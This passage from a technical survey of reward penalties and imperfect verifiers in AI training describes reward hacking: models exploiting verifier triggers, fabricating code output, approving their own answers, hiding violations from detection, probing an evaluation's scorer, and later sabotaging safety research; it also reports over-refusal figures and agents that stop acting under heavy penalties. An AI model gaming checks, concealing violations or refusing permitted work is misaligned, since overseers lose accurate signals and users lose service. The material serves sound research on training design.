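The term cf is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Without it, the reward is the one from Section 2 with c(d − f) in place of c. The sufficient weight of 1,010 becomes 1,010/(d − f), or about 1,263 for a proxy with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Doing nothing no longer helps an agent avoid false alarms, so false alarms set no upper limit on c.

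In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors of this kind random. They call an error systematic if it depends on the content of the task and the answer, for instance if the verifier accepts anything that contains a certain word. They study language models trained on a verifier's marks. The model writes several answers to a problem, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A wrong answer corresponds to a violation. The mark is the whole reward, with no separate task reward to set a penalty against, so such experiments measure the effect of verifier errors but not of c.

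Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what random errors should do in this setting. Their central quantity is Youden's index J, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the notation used here, J = (1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their simplest model gives

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

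where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, provided that the model sometimes gives a right one to begin with. If J is zero, nothing improves on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues corrupted the marks of a small language model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J as predicted.

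Other experiments also found training robust to verifier errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one of these, Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, which makes d − f only 0.2. Their model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all marks were correct. When they reversed half the marks, so that d − f was zero, the model didn't learn.

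This robustness has limits that the theory doesn't explain. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the marks, although d − f was 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that the best result stayed within 2 points of clean training when they reversed up to 15% of the marks, one whole group of answers at a time, but fell by 3 to 4.7 points when they reversed 10% of the marks individually. Slower learning can also mean a worse final model if training stops after a fixed number of steps. The effect also depends on the type of error. In the Python experiment, the score was 20.8 without errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed violations.

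Real verifiers seem to have values of d − f well above zero on ordinary answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. The survey gives figures for one set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so d − f was about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so d − f was about 0.50. If those errors were random, both verifiers would be good enough for training, and a penalty about twice as large would make up for the judge's lower d − f.

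### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by adding them to an exact verifier. Two small language models had to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors slowed the improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy.

In other runs, the verifier also accepted every answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the exact verifier. With "python", it fell to 0.6%. Training also changed the rest of the answers. In the "Certainly" runs, the model opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but once every answer received the full reward, it had nothing more to learn from. In the "python" runs, it wrote some code, didn't run it, and made up the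 output.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues looked at how good the answers containing a trigger were before training. If such answers are common and worse than average, rewarding them spreads bad habits and accuracy collapses. If they are better than average, accuracy stalls. A rare trigger that appears in bad answers usually disappears by itself, because the model seldom produces it and the verifier's correct marks discourage it.

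A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. One faulty verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and accuracy stalled. A second accepted such errors in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result was worse because training pushed the model steadily in that direction. Rejecting correct answers did less harm, even in extreme cases. One verifier rejected every answer in English. At first that was almost every answer, but then one of the models learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

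Errors that nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept any answer with a reasonable-sounding opening. After training against it, 94% of a model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But models don't exploit every error. Weak tests for programming tasks inflated one model's training reward without affecting its accuracy on new tasks, and the number of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. The survey concludes that the harm depends more on whether a policy can find and repeat an error than on how often the error occurs at first.

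The policy therefore partly controls d. If f is zero and every hidden violation has the same d, an agent can lower its expected penalty only by committing fewer violations. If some ways of hiding work better than others, it can also lower d. Reducing d from 0.001 to 0 is worth 0.3 points at c = 300 and 3 points at c = 3,000. A larger penalty thus increases the incentive to conceal violations as well as the incentive to be honest. If the agent can reach d = 0, the original example applies and no weight works.

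Detection may also get harder as a system becomes more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The researchers measured this on fixed sets of answers rather than during training, so it is only indirect evidence. Information about the verifier is also valuable to an agent because it can help the agent avoid detection. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

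If people inspect 1% of runs, chosen at random after the runs have ended, and judge them correctly, d is at least 0.01 for every violation, however often the proxy misses it. With no false alarms, a c above 30 then deters the hidden violation. This works only if the inspectors can recognise the violation, which Section 6 gives reasons to doubt, and if the agent can't influence or predict which runs they inspect.

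Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. When accuracy had only stalled, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was mostly enough to restore it. Preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Since the experiment had no penalty weight c, it doesn't show whether a larger c could have compensated for using the exact verifier less often.

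### Why a better score can mean a worse policy

How an imperfect proxy ranks all policies matters, even if its best policy is also the best under the exact verifier, because training moves through many policies and usually stops before the optimum.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives an example with a cleaning robot. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy reward is 1 for each room. Cleaning all three is the best policy under both rewards. But if the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic and bedroom, its proxy reward rises from 1 to 2 while its true reward falls from 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together and there isn't time for all three, a robot that maximizes the proxy will clean the attic and bedroom, even though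 cleaning the kitchen has a higher true reward.

They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies such that the first function gives a higher expected reward to one and the second function gives a higher expected reward to the other. Otherwise the functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same expected reward. Two functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies identically, including ties.

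Their main theorem is that any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies are equivalent on that set if it contains an open set. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. Rewards depend only on the current step, and policies choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state.

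The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. These visit counts are the policy's coordinates, and a reward function gives the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. From any point in an open set, such a step stays inside the set if it is small enough.

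The theorem applies to both the exact and proxy versions of the penalised reward if the state records everything the verdicts depend on. So for any penalty c, some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one, unless the two versions rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial. Considering only policies within some ε > 0 of the best doesn't rule this out, because that set also contains an open set.

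The three policies from the start of this section show how large the disagreement can be. Take d = 0.001, f = 0 and c = 600, so that the honest policy has the highest score under both verifiers:

| Policy | Exact penalised reward | Proxy penalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hidden violation | −599.1 | 0.3 |
| Open violation | −599 | −599 |

An agent that starts with open violations can raise its proxy score by 599.3 points by hiding them, although its true score falls by 0.1. Becoming honest after that adds only another 0.3 to the proxy score. Honest behavior still maximizes the proxy, but nearly all of the available gain comes from hiding violations.

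The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not how large it is or whether training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. The theorem also doesn't rule out the guarantees of Section 2. With random errors, the exact reward subtracts c for each violation and the proxy in effect subtracts c(d − f), so the two usually rank some policies differently and are hackable. But in Section 2's example, every ε-maximiser is still δ-aligned if c is above 1,010/(d − f). Being δ-aligned requires few violations, and a proxy can achieve that without ranking every pair of policies correctly.

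Skalse and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. For any reward function, they show that there is a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward function that is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this needs an extra condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or are hackable. The corrected result shows only that some safe proxy exists, which doesn't help a designer tell whether a particular verifier is one.

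*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice. It starts from an ordinary policy, such as typical human driving, on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than that policy earns. This can happen even if the proxy passes every check on ordinary behaviour, because optimisation may lead to behaviour where the correlation no longer holds.

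### Measuring the damage with an exact verifier

In most applications, nobody can measure how far a proxy is from the truth, because no exact verifier exists. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has one. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work through all of them.

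A language model with 4 billion parameters receives the rules and a decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. The exact verifier finds every smallest set of features that is enough to settle the decision. It scores the explanation on precision, the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set, and recall, the share of one such set that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has full recall but a precision of 0.375, for a combined score of 0.55.

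Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this verifier in seven ways:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so extra ones cost nothing.
- The recall-only verifier drops precision from the score.
- The noisy verifier misreads whether the text cites each feature, with a fixed probability.
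- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
- The stale verifier works from a version of the rules with one rule missing.
- The last version uses another language model to judge which features the text cites.

They trained the model against each version for 150 steps while the exact verifier scored the same explanations in the background. The true score was 0.731 before training. The table gives the true score on 96 new cases after training, with two values where they trained twice. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The average gap is positive if the verifier scores explanations too high on average.

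| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
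| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to cite irrelevant features in its explanations. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the change. The outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation the maximum score, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The coarse, stale and judge verifiers did little or no harm, because they mostly ranked explanations correctly even when the scores were wrong.

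Noise at 15% changes the reading of about 80% of explanations, and it did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier. A designer could have seen the failure with the noisy verifier, because it reported scores well below the true ones. The failure would have been harder to see with the sufficiency verifier, which reported 0.940 when the true score was 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues want to predict such outcomes before training. They audit a verifier by giving it prewritten explanations with known true scores and measuring its selection error and average gap. They combine this with a short trial run to measure how often the verifier gives every explanation in a group the same score. In their main set of runs, the loss of true score was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that changed the model. The constant of proportionality was 1.81 for verifiers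 that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low.

The title's emphasis on optimistic verifiers rests on that difference, which depends partly on how steps are counted. The sufficiency and 15% noise verifiers have similar selection errors, and their losses were also similar, at 0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency and 0.193 and 0.223 for noise. Sufficiency looks more harmful only after adjusting for how often each verifier changed the model, which was in 55 to 66% of steps for sufficiency and in every step for noise. The constants were also fitted after those runs had finished.

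They then repeated the work with different software and a second model. The sufficiency verifier reduced the true score in all ten new runs, clearly in seven. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, much smaller than the original average of 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. One result suggests that ability matters, because the second model lost almost nothing at first, but a better-prepared version of it lost 0.087. The audit therefore seems to predict the kind of failure, at least for small models on this task, but not how bad it will be.

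A verifier can score prepared examples too low and still score a model's own writing too high. The language-model judge scored the audit's texts slightly too low, but at the start of training it gave the model's own explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. The audit detected the sufficiency verifier's vulnerability to padding because the researchers had anticipated it and included a text that cited every feature. Without that text, the verifier would have looked much safer.

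## Verifier penalties in the training of language models

For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt followed by the model's answer, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then usually to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point.

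In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. If two answers score R_1 and R_2, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(R_1 − R_2))), which is 73% when the first scores one point higher. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and the scores have no fixed range. The sufficient weight c in Section 2 depends on the range B, so that result gives no usable value here, and developers have had to set c in other ways.

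A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known result or running tests on code. It is usually 1 or 0 and often makes up the whole reward, as in the training experiments of Section 7.

### Four ways to combine rules with a preference score

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked people to trick the chatbot into breaking a given rule, and trained a model on the results to predict violations. If R is the preference score and v_i is the predicted probability that an answer breaks rule i, the main part of Sparrow's reward is

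W(R) − (1/n)[W(v_1) + … + W(v_n)].

W subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. The original formula adds scores for compliance, which is equivalent.

Because of W, multiplying every v_i by 1,000 changes nothing. The weight depends instead on how often the model breaks each rule. If 1% of answers break a rule and the predictions are always certain and correct, the penalty for a violation is about 0.44 standard deviations of the preference score. If one answer in 10,000 breaks it, the penalty is about 4.3. The penalty grows as violations become rarer, but only roughly in proportion to 1/√q, whereas c had to be far above 1/q in Section 4's driving example.

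Sparrow's reward also has a large fixed penalty for badly formatted messages, which a program can detect exactly. This penalty is the part of the reward closest to Remark 1.

Training on preferences alone made the chatbot more popular with raters but also more likely to break rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and raters still preferred the result to the untrained chatbot. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It didn't get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they collected too little data on these rules, and that web searches supplied convincing support for bad answers.

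Sparrow could also write eight candidate answers and show the one with the highest score. The score is a preference term multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the answer complies with each rule. With 23 rules, an answer that has a 99% chance of breaking one rule and is sure to follow the others loses only 18% of its score, because 0.01^(1/23) is 0.82.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) switches between two scores instead of adding them. One reward model rates helpfulness (R_h) and another rates safety (R_s), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

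- R_s, if the prompt is tagged as likely to elicit an unsafe answer or if R_s is below 0.15
- R_h, otherwise.

Training then rescales and standardises the result. The switch needs no penalty weight, but it doesn't always rank safe answers above unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with R_s = 0.14 scores higher than a safe but useless one with R_h = 0.05. On Meta's test data, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of unsafe answers.

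Meta's researchers also varied the amount of safety data used in training. Adding more made the model much safer on risky prompts without lowering its average helpfulness score. However, on a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the model's refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) adjusts the weight during training, as in the multiplier methods of Section 4. A cost model gives each answer a cost C, which is positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is safe. The goal is to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C + d at or below zero, where d is a margin that the designer chooses. In effect, the model trains on

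(R − cC)/(1 + c),

and c rises while the average cost is too high and falls otherwise. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on a test set had dropped from 53.1% to 2.5%, and raters also found the answers more helpful. The researchers tried fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 for comparison. The extreme ones favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did less well than the adjusted weight.

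The limit applies to the average cost, not to the violation probability q. With a limit of d = 0, nine very safe answers with a cost of −1 offset one very harmful answer with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards fit the weights before reinforcement learning starts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

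R + w_1φ_1 + … + w_Nφ_N.

To find the weights, they generate good and bad answers to the same prompts and rank them by the policy. For each pair, the loss is

max{0, 1 + (total reward of the worse answer) − (total reward of the better answer)},

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the preference score puts a forbidden answer three points ahead of a polite refusal, the rule terms have to favour the refusal by four. The fit therefore measures how large the penalty must be on actual examples, so the designer doesn't need to know the range of R.

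The rules also penalise refusing a request that the policy allows. OpenAI's first model trained on human safety labels got a perfect safety score but refused every acceptable request in the test. The labelled data contained too few refusals marked as bad, and the researchers had to add more before they could use this model as a baseline.

People graded the large models in the table and an automated grader graded the medium ones, so scores are comparable only between models of the same size. Two column headings for the medium models appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix, and the figures here correct for that.

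| Model and reward | No forbidden content | Acceptable request not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Large, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Large, human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Large, fitted rule weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Medium, fitted rule weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Medium, weights set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Medium, the same weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% |

Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten cut forbidden content from 3.8% to 1.4% of answers but raised needless refusals from 9.7% to 12.3%. The added refusals are an example of the problem described in Section 2, where too much weight on the penalty leads a system to do nothing, which for a language model means refusing to answer.

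### What developers use now

Since 2025, developers have relied more on verifiable rewards, especially for mathematics, programming and agents that use tools. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that agent training has largely converged on methods that compare several answers to the same prompt. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For requests without an exact checker, developers often have a language model grade the answer against a checklist. They still use preference scores for qualities such as style, which are hard to write as rules. The developers of the largest commercial models publish few details of their rewards, so it is hard to say how common any formula is.

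Researchers have also continued to work on adjusted weights. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms that provably converge and don't need a fitted reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter requirement that every policy run during training, including those run only to collect feedback, must satisfy the safety limits with high probability.

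### How standardising cancels the size of the penalty

GRPO samples a group of answers, often eight, to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is a violation and loses c. If c is large enough to swamp the differences in task reward, the average falls by c/8. The violation is then 7c/8 below the average, and each of the other answers is c/8 above it. The variance is

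[(7c/8)² + 7(c/8)²]/8 = 7c²/64,

so the standard deviation is √7·c/8, or about 0.33c. Dividing by it cancels c. The violation's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, and that of each other answer is 1/√7, or about +0.38. (Programs that divide by seven instead of eight when computing the variance get −2.47 and +0.35.)

Differences in task reward don't depend on c, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them as c grows. Two acceptable answers whose task rewards differ by 1 have advantages that differ by about 8/(√7·c), or 3/c. The table shows a group in which the violation and four acceptable answers succeed (R = 1) and the other three acceptable answers fail (R = 0).

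| Penalty c | Violation | Acceptable success | Acceptable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 2 | −1.98 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.51 | +0.20 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.39 | +0.36 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.379 | +0.376 |

At c = 10, training already makes failed but acceptable answers more likely, and at c = 1,000 it rewards them almost as much as successes. This happens only in groups that contain a violation, which are 57% of groups if each answer has a 10% chance of being a violation and fewer than 1% if the chance is 0.1%. If all eight answers in a group are violations, every answer loses the same amount, so the penalty has no effect.

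Standardising also undermines the guarantee from Section 2, because no violation can score below −2.65, however harmful it is. Suppose a model has a risky style that always succeeds but leads to a violation once in 1,000 answers, and a careful style that always fails but never leads to a violation. With c = 1,000,000, the risky style has an expected penalised reward of −999 and the careful one 0. If each group has four answers in each style, more than 99% of groups contain no violation, and in those the risky answers get +1 and the careful ones −1. In a group with one violation, the risky answers average −0.38. Over all groups, the risky style averages about +0.99, so training favours it. In such groups, the risky style would have to cause violations about a quarter of the time before training favoured the careful one, however large c is.

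Developers can avoid the problem in several ways, with different side effects:

- They can subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Li and Shi cite Liu and colleagues, who removed the division in 2025 for other reasons. The violation then gets about −7c/8, and task differences keep their size. But rare, huge penalties bring back the noise described in Section 4. If the algorithm also limits the length of each update, as Sparrow's did, it partly cancels c again.
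- They can standardise the task reward and the penalty separately, multiply the penalty by c afterwards, and then add the two. In the example with two styles, c above about 660 would then make training favour the careful style.
- They can keep c close to the range of the task reward. With c = 2, violations rank below all other answers and successes still clearly beat failures. This preserves what the model learns about the task, but it doesn't deter rare violations.

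Standardising over a whole batch instead of each group doesn't help much. Violations make up a smaller share of a batch, so a violation's advantage can exceed 2.65. But c still cancels, and the shrinkage now affects every prompt in the batch.

### Pairing the penalty with a credit

Li and Shi standardise separately. Li works at Pine AI, whose AI agents make phone calls for customers. The paper's motivating example is an agent that must not call outside business hours or skip a bank's identity checks. Breaking such rules often makes the agent more successful, so a reward for success alone encourages violations. A simple program can detect each violation as it happens, but not whether a call is going well.

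The method keeps the reward for success and adds a second channel that scores individual actions against rules. When an action breaks a rule, the penalty c applies only to that action's tokens, and when an action fulfils a rule, such as completing a required check, its tokens earn a credit. This gives the model much more information than a single verdict on the whole trajectory, but it works only for rules about identifiable actions.

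The credit is there because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Early in training, all the answers in a group may fail. The success reward is then the same for every answer, so the model can learn only from the penalty. Li and Shi call the result the inaction trap. It is the same problem as the cauldron robot that stands still in Section 4, but standardising makes it worse because it scales even a tiny penalty up to full size when nothing else differs within the group.

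In a theorem-proving test with a 30-billion-parameter model, all three runs with only a penalty for faulty proof steps ended with a success rate near zero. With an added credit for progress, one run recovered completely, but the other two still collapsed. Rewards without any penalty worked in every run. The credit therefore helps but doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

The full method also begins with a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, since a credit can't reinforce something the model never tries. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. No reward led the agent to discover this behaviour, but a single demonstration was enough. The method phases out the penalty and credit once the agent follows the rules consistently.

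On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only for success broke a rule in nearly every run. With the full method, almost all runs had no violations, and success stayed high. Li and Shi then penalised destructive commands on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. The table shows averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

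| | Success reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per task | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per task | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by a factor of 5.6, and the agent didn't achieve this by doing nothing. But it solved only about one task in ten with either reward. Li and Shi acknowledge that they haven't yet shown the same benefit in a capable agent, which may have more to gain from breaking rules. They also wrote the rules by hand and didn't test live phone calls.

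Penalties did harm when the rules had little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before acting" made the agent stop acting within a few training steps. Rules from the airline's own policy avoided this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained only for success. No rule covered the hard part of the task, which was working out what the customer wanted.

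Li and Shi also replaced the rule program with a copy of the model that judged its own actions. The copy caught every violation, and 94% of its objections were correct, but violations stayed at about 0.94 per run, compared with 0.38 for the rule program, and the agent never completed a task. Li and Shi blame the 6% of objections that were mistaken, and they call the rule program decisive in every run. However, the rule program's success rate of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47, would result from one run succeeding fully and two failing. Three runs are too few to say why the self-judging model did worse, and random errors this small did little damage in the experiments of Section 7.

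According to the paper's acknowledgements, an AI coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the text, and the researchers directed and reviewed its work. The code is public, so others can check the results.

### Checklists as verifiers

Many requests have several requirements and no exact checker. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each request into a list of yes-or-no questions. Another model answers these questions about a response, and the basic reward is the share of requirements the response meets. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3.

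Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no answer in a group is fully correct, but it also changes the goal. R_a is the product of the item verdicts, so it is 1 only if every requirement is met. The checklist reward is the average of the verdicts, so an answer that meets nine out of ten requirements would receive 0.9 even if the tenth is a safety rule. A checklist is therefore better suited to the task reward than to the penalty, unless failing any safety item sets the reward to its minimum.

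Dash and colleagues prove that averaging K item verdicts reduces the variance caused by random verifier errors to at most 1/(4K), if the errors are independent. Judging single items instead of whole answers also made the verdicts more accurate. A model with 20 billion parameters accepted 48% of correct whole answers and rejected 66% of incorrect ones, but it accepted 87% of correct items and rejected 72% of incorrect ones. In the notation of Section 7, d − f rose from 0.14 to 0.59.

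They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on requests whose requirements a program can also check, such as length limits and required words. This let them measure the true result on a test called IFEval, where the model scored 73.9% before training.

| Source of the checklist | Verifier | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20 billion parameters | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | Model before training | 73.8% |
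| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 billion parameters | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 120 billion parameters | 84.0% |
| True requirements | 20 billion parameters | 85.9% |
| True requirements | Exact program | 87.2% |

These runs lasted 200 steps. After 500 steps, DeepSeek-R1's checklists gave scores of 84.2% with the smaller verifier and 85.0% with the larger one, while the exact program reached 88.9%. With the smaller verifier, a better checklist raised the score at step 200 by 7.3 points, far more than the 1.6 points gained by using a verifier six times as large. So even for these simple requirements, writing down what counts as acceptable was a bigger obstacle than judging it. With the larger verifier, a single verdict on the whole answer worked slightly better than a checklist (85.6% against 85.0%).

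In other runs, the model being trained was also its own verifier, so it could raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its true score fell to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues countered this by also training the verifier on labelled examples and by penalising it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. In the version trained only on fixed examples, reducing the weight of this penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the score from 74.8% to 75.6%, probably because the heavier penalty also suppressed correct approvals. The best version reached 77.0%, well below the results with a separate verifier, and it still needed labelled examples as an outside source of verdicts. All the experiments used one model size and requirements that split neatly into separate items.

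### Penalising hacks that a developer detects

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines the wider effects of reward hacking, the exploitation of verifier errors described in Section 7. The researchers gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's actual training that were known to be hackable. One hack makes a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. After the model learned to hack, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging AI safety research.

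Penalising detected hacks prevented this wider misbehaviour when it stopped the model from learning to hack. The penalty worked with either a hack detector or a general preference model, but the researchers warn that a developer may not be able to detect every hack. Missed violations could do more harm than the count m in Section 7 indicates, since a rewarded hack in one task can affect behaviour in others.

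The study also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on detecting hacks, which was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in those tasks. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still hacked almost every time. The harm thus seems to come partly from the model learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, and a penalty doesn't stop the model from learning this from hacks that go undetected.

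Some developers also keep graders from reading a model's written reasoning during training, because penalising bad intentions in that reasoning could teach the model to hide them instead of giving them up.
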